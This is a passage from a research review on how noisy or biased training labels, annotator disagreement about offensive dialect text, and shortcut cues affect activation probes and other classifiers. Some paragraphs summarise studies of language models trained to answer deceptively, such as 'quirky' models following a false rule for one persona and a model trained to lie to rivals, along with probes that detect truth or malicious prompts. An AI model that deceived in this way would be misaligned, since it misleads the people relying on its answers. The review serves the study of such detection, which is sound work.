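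They then replaced some training labels with wrong ones, chosen in two ways. For random errors, they picked one of the wrong options with equal probability. For "confusable-pair" errors, they always used the wrong option that models trained on clean labels rated most plausible. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, but they lowered performance by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. Confusable-pair errors in 20% of the labels lowered it by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate.

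Part of the reason is that random errors are spread across the wrong options. In Laya's largest task, which has twelve options, a 20% rate of random errors gives each wrong option less than 2% of a class's labels, far below the correct option's share. Confusable-pair errors give all 20% to one similar option. Khan and Misri did not test errors that all go to one implausible option, so it isn't clear how much of the extra damage comes from the concentration and how much from the similarity. They also ran each noisy condition only once, and they used the test items to help choose the similar options, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, four runs with clean labels differed by only 0.1 points, so a gap of 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

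Khan and Misri's data also hint at which kind of error is more natural. A second language model, from another family, disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 of those disagreements the question offered named options, and in 16 of the 33 the second model picked the same rival that the confusable-pair errors use. They estimate that a 3.5% error rate would cause a loss of 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they all went to the rival.

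In every noisy run, Laya's average confidence fell below its accuracy. The formula for random flips predicts a similar effect, because the flips move a probe's probabilities towards 0.5. The match is loose because Laya's trainer also adjusted the confidence using labels that contained the same errors.

This comparison does not apply directly to the forum, where a post is either disrespectful or not. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so always replacing a label with the same wrong one is the same as flipping it. Errors in a yes/no label can follow a pattern only if they depend on something else in the text.

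Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, tested both situations with BERT, an older and smaller language model that they fine-tuned on labels with 5 to 20% errors. They used three kinds of error: random errors, errors that always replace a class with the same wrong class, and "concentrated" errors, made by relabelling texts that lie close together in a feature space. On web search snippets in eight classes, accuracy was 88.6% with random errors, 82.5% with the fixed wrong class and 79.4% with concentrated errors. On film reviews in two classes, the figures were 89.9%, 89.4% and 86.0%. The first two of these should be nearly equal, because with two classes there is only one wrong label to assign.

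Of these, concentrated errors are the most similar to the dialect bias, because they all fall on one kind of text. Dang and colleagues meant them to imitate an attacker who poisons the training data, but an annotator's habit would mislabel that text less consistently. The loss of about 4 points is an average over all test reviews, so if BERT learned the wrong label for one cluster, its accuracy on that cluster must have fallen by much more.

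### Repairing a training corpus

Researchers can also try to remove errors that a dataset already contains. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) does this for word sense disambiguation, in which a classifier decides which dictionary sense a word has in its sentence, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Systems for this task usually train on SemCor, a corpus with 226,036 labelled words, and for years their scores stayed between 79 and 83%.

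Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the whole corpus, at a cost of $866. It chose a different sense for 21.3% of the words. They then retrained three published systems, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, with the original settings, so that only the labels changed. These systems are supervised classifiers that train their own text encoders, not probes on frozen activations. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on Raganato, the standard test set, and Maru, a corrected version of it. People had labelled both test sets earlier, and the relabelling did not change them. The last row is Glite LENS, a newer system that Philippov and colleagues built.

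| System | Raganato, old training labels | Raganato, new training labels | Maru, old training labels | Maru, new training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| Glite LENS | 80.8 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 87.4 |

The three older systems gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on Raganato and 5.3 to 6.2 on Maru. Glite LENS gained about as much, so its newer design did not make up for the old labels. This agrees with the theoretical result that a better algorithm cannot recover what biased labels leave out.

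SemCor's annotators seem to have chosen the first sense in the dictionary, which lists each word's senses in order of frequency, too often. The first sense accounted for 73.7% of the old labels and 68.1% of the new ones. After retraining, the three older systems improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words whose correct sense is not the first, and got 0.5 to 3.3 points worse on the rest. The overall gain of 3 points is therefore much smaller than the gain on the words that the errors affected.

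The gains were larger on the corrected test set. Random errors in Raganato's labels can't explain this, because they would have to affect nearly half of the test words to halve a gain. More plausibly, Raganato contains some of the same first-sense errors as SemCor, so a system trained on the old labels gets credit for repeating them. The biased probes in the dialect example benefited from biased test labels in the same way.

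The retrained systems scored higher on labels that people had assigned independently, which they would not have done by imitating GPT-5.5 alone. Labels from the open model Gemma 4 31B also differed from SemCor's on about a fifth of the words, most often on verbs, as GPT-5.5's did, and retraining on them raised Raganato scores by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Philippov and colleagues call the 21% a rate of disagreement, not of error, because many dictionary senses are so close that lexicographers disagree about them too. They did not corrupt 21% of the labels at random for comparison, so the experiment shows that structured errors did harm but not how much more harm they did than random ones.

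### Activation probes with shuffled labels

Researchers usually corrupt the training labels of activation probes at random. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels in a test over 113 datasets, and others shuffle all the labels as a control. No one seems to have directly compared probes trained on biased labels with probes trained on randomly corrupted labels at the same error rate.

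*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of computer-using agents that meet malicious instructions on the screen, used shuffled labels to train a probe with 107,520 inputs. The probe ranked the training examples perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.492 on correctly labelled test examples.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predicted whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. Their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged 0.54 to 0.58, and 0.62 in one case. Choosing a layer by its score can therefore make a probe that has learned nothing look slightly better than chance.

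These results fit the formula for random flips. When the classes are equally common, shuffling has the same effect as flipping half of the labels, so the factor $1-2r$ is zero. The medical study concludes that its probes detect correctness and not some spurious structure, but shuffling the labels cannot rule out spurious structure. It breaks the link between the labels and every property of the text, including dialect, length and topic, so a probe that had learned only to recognise a dialect would also fall to 0.5.

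### Alice's labels and Bob's labels

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known experiment with systematically wrong labels and activation probes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 yes/no datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. For example, the faulty rule for addition was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and the rule for product reviews was to call a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

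Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another. To compare methods they set a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. A probe's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

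The main tests were these:

- **From Alice to Bob.** The probe trained on Alice's prompts and labels and had to find the correct answer in Bob's prompts, where the model's output followed the faulty rule. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85.
- **From Bob to Alice.** The probe trained on Bob's prompts and labels. In Alice's prompts it did not switch to following the model's output, although that output was now correct.
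- **From easy to hard questions, both with Alice.** Training on only the easiest quarter of the questions made the probes slightly worse on the hardest quarter.
- **From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.** This combines both difficulties. The best method recovered 75% of the gap and reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

The best method in both tests with Bob's prompts was logistic regression on contrast pairs, in which the probe reads the activations for the question followed by "true" together with those for the question followed by "false". Plain logistic regression recovered 81% and 68% in the two tests, and the difference of means recovered 76% and 69%. Probes on middle layers usually predicted the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead.

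This is strong evidence that a probe can track what a model represents as true when the model's output is false. It does not show that a probe still works when trained on wrong labels, because in the tests from Alice to Bob the probe learned only from correct ones. The wrong labels were used to fine-tune the language model.

To measure the floor, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on wrong labels, and it failed to track the truth. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's labels had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.86, so the truth was almost as easy to read from Bob's prompts as from Alice's. Both probes used final-layer activations, so the difference must come from the labels. In the task on squaring numbers, where Bob again counts an answer as correct if its first digit is one too high, the floor was 0.26, which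 means the probe ranked false statements above true ones about three times out of four.

The test from Bob to Alice also suggests that if the forum team trains its probe on biased labels, the probe may stay biased even on posts where the language model itself would give the right answer if asked.

Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that Marks and Tegmark also tested, uses no labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, with Alice and with Bob, it recovered 15%. Although it did not use Bob's labels, it did worse than a probe trained on correct labels for a quarter of Alice's questions.

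Mallen and colleagues did not test flipping the same number of labels at random, so their results don't measure how much of the damage came from the pattern of Bob's errors. Their setup is also simpler than most real cases. Bob follows a fixed rule, and the language model was fine-tuned to distinguish only two characters. Bob's name also appears in every prompt where the labels are wrong, whereas a forum post contains no sign that an annotator will misjudge it.

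### Correct labels that fit two concepts

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels alone cannot determine which of the two a probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it gave rivals a false answer every time.

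A probe trained on the ally trials, with correct labels for the secret bit, had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials at the final layer, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Its training labels were equally correct for the secret bit and for the answer the player should get. On rival trials those two labels are opposites, so any probe's AUROCs for them add up to exactly one, and the first probe's AUROC for the answer the game calls for was 0.994. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival-trial activations. The first probe's low score alone could therefore mislead a developer into concluding that the model had learned to hide the truth.

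The same ambiguity did not always lead to the same result. Probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 in a Llama model and 0.969 in a Mistral model, both of which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B under various instructions to deceive, Jayabahu compared two probes that were trained on ally trials and classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the probe trained under the same instruction as the test trials scored 0.080, while the probe trained under a different instruction scored 0.986.

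Jayabahu points out that the probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 instead of 350, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement. The bit also appears in the prompt, and the probe might be reading a stored copy of it instead of anything like a belief. For the forum, the experiment means that correcting every label may not be enough. If all the disrespectful posts among the 200 contain a swear word and none of the acceptable ones do, the labels fit "swearing" as well as "disrespectful". The team would have to add polite insults and friendly swearing to separate the two.

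## Studies of annotators: whose judgement the labels record

Bob's labels followed a rule that the experimenters wrote, but the forum team's labels follow unwritten habits that its members may not know they have. Researchers have measured such habits by asking different people, or similar people with different instructions, to label the same texts. Most of this work is about offensive language, which is close to the forum's problem, but very little of it involves activation probes.

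### Dialect and offensiveness

The best-known case is African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers and used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

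They then trained a small neural network on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first network classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of White users. The second network wrongly classified 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in the other group. These rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so they leave out any harmless AAE tweet that the annotators had marked as offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

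The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The first collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, and if that search found more truly offensive tweets in AAE than in other English, correct labels would also correlate with dialect. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment in the 2019 study, in which three separate groups of workers judged the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

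A few lines of instructions changed the labels on the same tweets by about ten percentage points. The experiment doesn't settle which labels are right. Sap and colleagues point out that workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of them were White. Still, it means that the wording of the forum team's labelling guide affects how posts in different dialects are labelled, even if the guide never mentions dialect.

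### Annotators' attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' own race explains these labels. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five posts contained harmless swearing, five were in AAE and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

Participants' attitudes were strongly correlated with how they rated the prejudiced posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (r = −0.57), while those who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). Participants who valued tradition found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). The posts with swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, were the kind of friendly or neutral posts that the forum team might mislabel.

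The associations were much weaker for the AAE posts, and White and Black participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found them. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Recruiting a racially mixed team of annotators may therefore improve dialect labels less than one would hope.

The 2021 study also looked at Perspective API, then a widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe this part as a pilot.

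### Countries and cultures

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of national differences. Five people from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled each of 1,580 English posts as hate or not, and the majority vote within each country became that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

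That figure needs a baseline, because any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts. Lee and colleagues computed one by drawing two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators, 100,000 times. The random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Pairs of countries disagreed on 21.2% on average, from 16.3% for Australia and Britain to 26.0% for Singapore and South Africa. These national differences are too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement between an average pair of countries would also appear between two randomly drawn groups.

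The differences between countries may partly reflect differences between recruitment platforms. Lee and colleagues recruited their Singaporean annotators on one platform, the Americans on another and everyone else on a third, and the Singaporeans' labels differed most from the rest.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) drew raters from more of the world but had fewer rate each post. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate 4,554 English comments, and at least three people from each region rated each comment. The majority view often differed between regions. For example, most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in the other four regions did not. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group.

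Agreement within each region was also very low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only slightly higher than agreement between regions. This is partly because Davani and colleagues picked half of the comments for being likely to cause disagreement. But when three annotators agree this little, three others from the same region might well produce a different majority.

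A third approach compares existing datasets with new ratings. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had volunteers from 87 countries rate examples from published datasets, then correlated each group's average rating with the original label. For the hate speech dataset DynaHate, the correlation was 0.70 for native speakers of English and 0.46 for everyone else. Part of this gap arises because native speakers supplied about 12 ratings per example and the others between three and four, which makes the second average noisier and lowers its correlation with any label. A rough correction based on the agreement within each group removes about half of the gap.

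### What majority voting removes

Most datasets record only the majority label. Whether this helps depends on how common the mistaken reading is among the annotators. Suppose a share $m$ of them reads a certain harmless dialect post as disrespectful, and five annotators drawn at random vote on it. The post gets the wrong label with probability

$$b = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, m^k (1-m)^{5-k}$$

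which is the $b$ of the earlier dialect example. If 30% of annotators misread such posts, voting reduces the error rate from 30% to 16%. But if only one annotator in five knows the dialect, so that $m$ is 0.8, voting raises it from 80% to 94%. With 15 annotators instead of five it would exceed 99%. A single annotator picked at random for each post would at least have recorded the minority reading 20% of the time. In the equations for the weight vector, with $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ equally long, the change from 80% to 94% raises the effect of dialect from 67% to 89% of the effect of disrespect.

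Annotators who know the dialect of a post, or whom the post insults, are often in the minority. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the group a post targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they have the most relevant experience and are the ones it would harm. They cite earlier evidence that majority labels match the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are rare in typical annotator pools.

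Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, build a classifier based on this argument. One part of their network models how each group of annotators judges posts, another models how judgements depend on the group a post is about (the target group), and the network adds the two. A platform can then choose whose view to weight most heavily for each kind of post, which is a policy choice that someone has to defend. The method also needs labels from the relevant annotators, and Gupta and colleagues mention that some pairings of annotator group and target group make up about 1% of real datasets, or about two posts in a set of 200.

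If only one member of the forum team labels each post, there is no vote and no disagreement to measure. Two members could label the same posts and compare their answers, but if they share a habit, they will agree with each other. In the 2019 experiment on dialect, pairs of workers gave the same answer 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. A reader could not tell from that figure that other instructions would have produced different labels.

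### Disagreement as signal and as error

Many researchers now argue that disagreement between annotators contains information and that datasets should preserve it. The studies of attitudes and countries support this view, because random mistakes would not correlate with annotators' beliefs or nationality. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed and assigned each a reason. Ambiguity, most often sarcasm, accounted for 44.3%, and subjectivity, such as personal views on a divisive topic, accounted for 37.5%.

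*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from 13 language models with human labels from 14 studies. The models disagreed with a human annotator mainly on texts that humans also disagreed about, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text or in the labelling instructions.

But some disagreement is plain error. Lee and colleagues' scheme for classifying disagreement includes a category for sloppy annotation. Davani and colleagues hid five obviously harmless comments among each participant's 40 items and removed everyone who got one wrong. Without such checks, careless answers would look like cultural differences. People often make mistakes even when a question has a checkable answer, and the annotators of TRIVIA+ did so almost a quarter of the time. The reason for a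 disagreement is also hard to tell from a single label. When two members of Lee's team assigned reasons separately, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Annotators' demographics only weakly predict their ratings, which suggests that most disagreement does not reflect group differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets, including D3CODE, and found that no single attribute, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

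Knowing which annotator gave a rating helps a model predict it far more than knowing the annotator's demographics. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings in five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. Adding age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions a little, and adding an arbitrary ID number for the annotator improved them much more. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither addition improved on the text alone. The demographic details had helped mainly when an annotator's combination of them was unique and so worked like an ID.

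Other studies found that demographics helped more. Adding them to the input of Fleisig and colleagues' model reduced its average error on a five-point toxicity scale from 0.88 to 0.79, and also adding survey answers about people's experience online reduced it to 0.69. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used the same data to test whether demographics improved four models that already had survey answers and past ratings. Demographics made almost no difference to three of the models but reduced the error of the best one from 0.69 to 0.61. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a network that sends each annotator's ratings through different components depending on demographics. It did especially well on datasets with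 high disagreement. However, it also received the annotator's identity, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the test annotators had appeared in training, so this result does not contradict Orlikowski and colleagues.

A weak group effect on individuals can still bias a dataset. Wang and colleagues give a formula for why. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average label that $n$ annotators give a text, $\bar{\hat{y}}$ the average prediction for them, and $\bar{p}$ the part of the labels that the text and the annotators' demographics determine. If what remains is independent between annotators with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

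$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}}-\bar{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}}-\bar{p})^2\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For a single annotator, personal variation can be so large that it hides any group effect. Averaged over many annotators, this variation shrinks towards zero, but the group effect remains. A probe trained on thousands of labels from one country would therefore learn that country's average view, with most of the personal variation removed.

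The forum is different because a few people label all 200 posts. If one of them dislikes sarcasm, they will probably dislike it in every post, which biases the labels systematically whether or not the person's demographic group shares that dislike. The success of ID numbers in the experiments of Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that such habits are stable enough for a model to learn. The low figures for demographics therefore give a small team little reassurance, and they mean that recruiting one person from each group would be a poor substitute for asking several people who know the boards.

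### Labels written by language models

Developers of probes increasingly avoid human annotators. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the training labels for linear toxicity probes come from another classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa. It scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The probes therefore learn to reproduce that classifier's labels, including any mistakes it makes about dialect.

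*How AI Fails* (2025) gives some reason to expect such mistakes. It tested toxic-bert, a different classifier from the same developer, on 10,000 texts in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE texts and 0.15 for the standard American English texts. The comparison has no correct labels to check the scores against, so some of the gap could come from differences in the texts' content.

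General-purpose language models also match some groups' judgements better than others'. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched the American majority on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95.3% for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore), so noisier labels from Singapore can't fully explain it. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in Singapore did not improve its match with Singaporean labels, which was 73.3%.

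GPT-4 is now an old model, but more recent tests have not removed the concern. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), five open models agreed only weakly with human toxicity labels (kappa 0.10 to 0.28). People also agree weakly on such labels, so these figures can't be read as error rates. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in texts with many AAE features as in texts with few, and that the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in the texts with many. *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark of emotion judgements across cultures, found that accuracy depended on the language of the prompt and that models did worst on languages and cultures with little training data.

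A team could try to recover the missing disagreement by having a model label text as different annotators would. Xu and colleagues found that these labels matched those of real people moderately well. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites similar work in which the spread of models' labels only partly reproduced human disagreement.

The usual safeguard is for people to check a sample by hand, as Checkervarty did for two concepts. This catches only the errors that the checkers recognise. If they misread a dialect in the same way as the model, they will approve its mistakes, and the high agreement will make the labels look more trustworthy. The sample may also contain very few of the affected posts. If one post in twenty is in dialect, a check of 60 labels will cover about three such posts. A hand check is much more useful when the checkers know the community and the sample deliberately includes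 its posts.

### From biased labels to biased probes

Concluding that a probe has inherited its annotators' bias requires evidence for several steps, and most of that evidence comes from other kinds of classifier.

| Step | Best evidence | Measured on activation probes? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels depend on who the annotators are and what they read first | Experiments with people | Not needed, since this happens before training |
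| A classifier learns the pattern in the labels | Neural networks trained on labelled tweets | Only with artificial errors, such as Bob's |
| It applies the pattern to text from elsewhere | The same networks, on other tweets | Not for dialect or culture |
| Better labels reduce the bias | Word sense classifiers trained on a relabelled corpus | Apparently not |

The second step is the safest to extend to probes, since the probe trained on Bob's labels learned his errors. The size of the effect is much less certain, and we can't estimate it for a probe on a modern language model from the 2019 figure of 46.3%.

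No published study seems to have scored a toxicity, politeness or emotion probe separately by dialect or by annotator group, but several have compared languages. *Qwen-Scope* reports that toxicity features overlapped unevenly between languages, and that features chosen with English labels worked to some extent in other languages. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a direction for pleasant and unpleasant emotion whose performance fell to chance when Qwen3-4B read the same stories in Japanese, Arabic or Russian. In a multilingual model, a direction found in the same way worked in all three languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a more careful design, which applies an English-trained probe for unsafe prompts to both literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture.

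*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) comes closest to testing for differences between annotator groups. It uses SAE features to predict how English and Chinese speakers rated the emotional content of words, and applies the predictor fitted to one group's ratings to the other group. The features aligned with both groups' ratings. But each group rated words in its own language, so the design can't separate cultural differences from differences in how the language model processes English and Chinese.

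This problem affects every comparison between languages. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), accuracy fell from 89% to 79% in Khmer for a probe trained in English, even at the layer that transferred best. Its labels concerned factual knowledge, where annotators' cultural views should matter little. A toxicity probe could lose as much accuracy for the same reason, even if its labels were unbiased. Some distinctions may also be missing from the activations a probe uses, in which case better labels would not help. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could detect Japanese honorifics at the end of a prompt but not whether the speaker was referring to an insider or an outsider, although that distinction affected the model's output.

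A cleaner test would keep the texts and activations fixed and change only the annotators. Lee and colleagues' dataset would allow this, because all 1,580 posts have labels from five countries. A researcher could train one probe per country on the same activations and score each probe against all five sets of labels. If the American probe matched American labels on new posts better than the Singaporean probe did, and the reverse held for Singaporean labels, the difference could come only from the labels.

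## Experiments that check which cue a probe uses

A probe can use the wrong cue even when every label is right. For example, if swear words fit the forum team's labels as well as disrespect does, the probe may detect swearing instead. A cue that predicts the training labels but isn't the concept they stand for is called a shortcut. If the shortcut also works on the 40 test posts, the test score won't reveal it. Researchers look for shortcuts by testing the probe on examples where the cue and the concept predict different labels, or by checking how well a classifier can predict the labels from the cue alone.

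### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes an early check for memorisation. It studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. A probe could score well by memorising each word's usual tag, without using any grammatical information in the activations. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

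| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot, but limiting its weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

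The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Earlier work had taken the higher accuracy to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The difference in selectivity makes that conclusion less certain. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if the layer contained less grammatical information.

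Control labels, unlike shuffled labels, follow one chosen property of the text, so they measure how easily a probe could exploit that property. The forum team could give each board a random label and train a probe to predict it from the posts' activations. A high score on new posts from those boards would mean that a probe can identify the board from the activations. A probe for disrespect could then use the board as a shortcut if some boards in the sample had more disrespectful posts than others.

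*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels in a similar way. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when the experimenters copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else about the activations does. In the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. The probes therefore use more than position.

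Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper also questions whether the probe alone explains its success on random tags, since the activations might help too. A probe with low selectivity could therefore have memorised its answers, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did, or that the model has no representation of grammar.

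### A shortcut that adds no accuracy

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe will often use a shortcut even when the concept alone predicts every label correctly. Their proof is about max-margin classifiers, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes, as it usually can for the forum's probe.

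Suppose an activation has just two features, one for disrespect and one for swearing, and the training set contains four kinds of post:

| Post | Disrespect feature | Swearing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly disrespectful | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barely acceptable | −1 | −0.5 |
| Very disrespectful, no swearing | 3 | −1 |
| Clearly friendly, with swearing | −3 | 1 |

The disrespect feature alone classifies all four correctly, and the nearest posts are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With weights of 0.894 on disrespect and 0.447 on swearing, a vector of the same length, the nearest posts are further away:

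$$0.894 \times 1 + 0.447 \times 0.5 = 1.118$$

The other two kinds of post are still at a distance of 2.236, so a max-margin classifier selects these weights. The weight on swearing is half the weight on disrespect, with no gain in accuracy. A harmless post with a disrespect value of −1 and a swearing value of 3 would score $-0.894 + 1.341 = 0.447$, and the probe would flag it.

The shortcut only has to separate the examples closest to the boundary. In the example, adding barely acceptable posts that contain swearing would change the weights, but adding more posts with obviously friendly swearing would not, because those are already far from the boundary. A team that wants to break a shortcut should therefore look for borderline cases.

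Kumar and colleagues then tested a method that deletes a concept from a model's activations by repeatedly training a probe for the concept and removing the probe's direction. They applied it to classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so deleting it should have made no difference. In one test, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the probe's training data, the classifier did no better than chance after the deletion. On two Twitter datasets, its accuracy fell below 60%. The probes had evidently learned features that the classifier needed for its task.

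Some researchers had deleted a concept with this method and taken a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used the concept. Kumar and colleagues found such drops even in classifiers that didn't use the concept, so a drop may only mean that the probe's direction also picked up other features.

### Malicious prompts and harmless rewrites

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in probes that detect malicious prompts to chatbots. The probes were support vector machines trained on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

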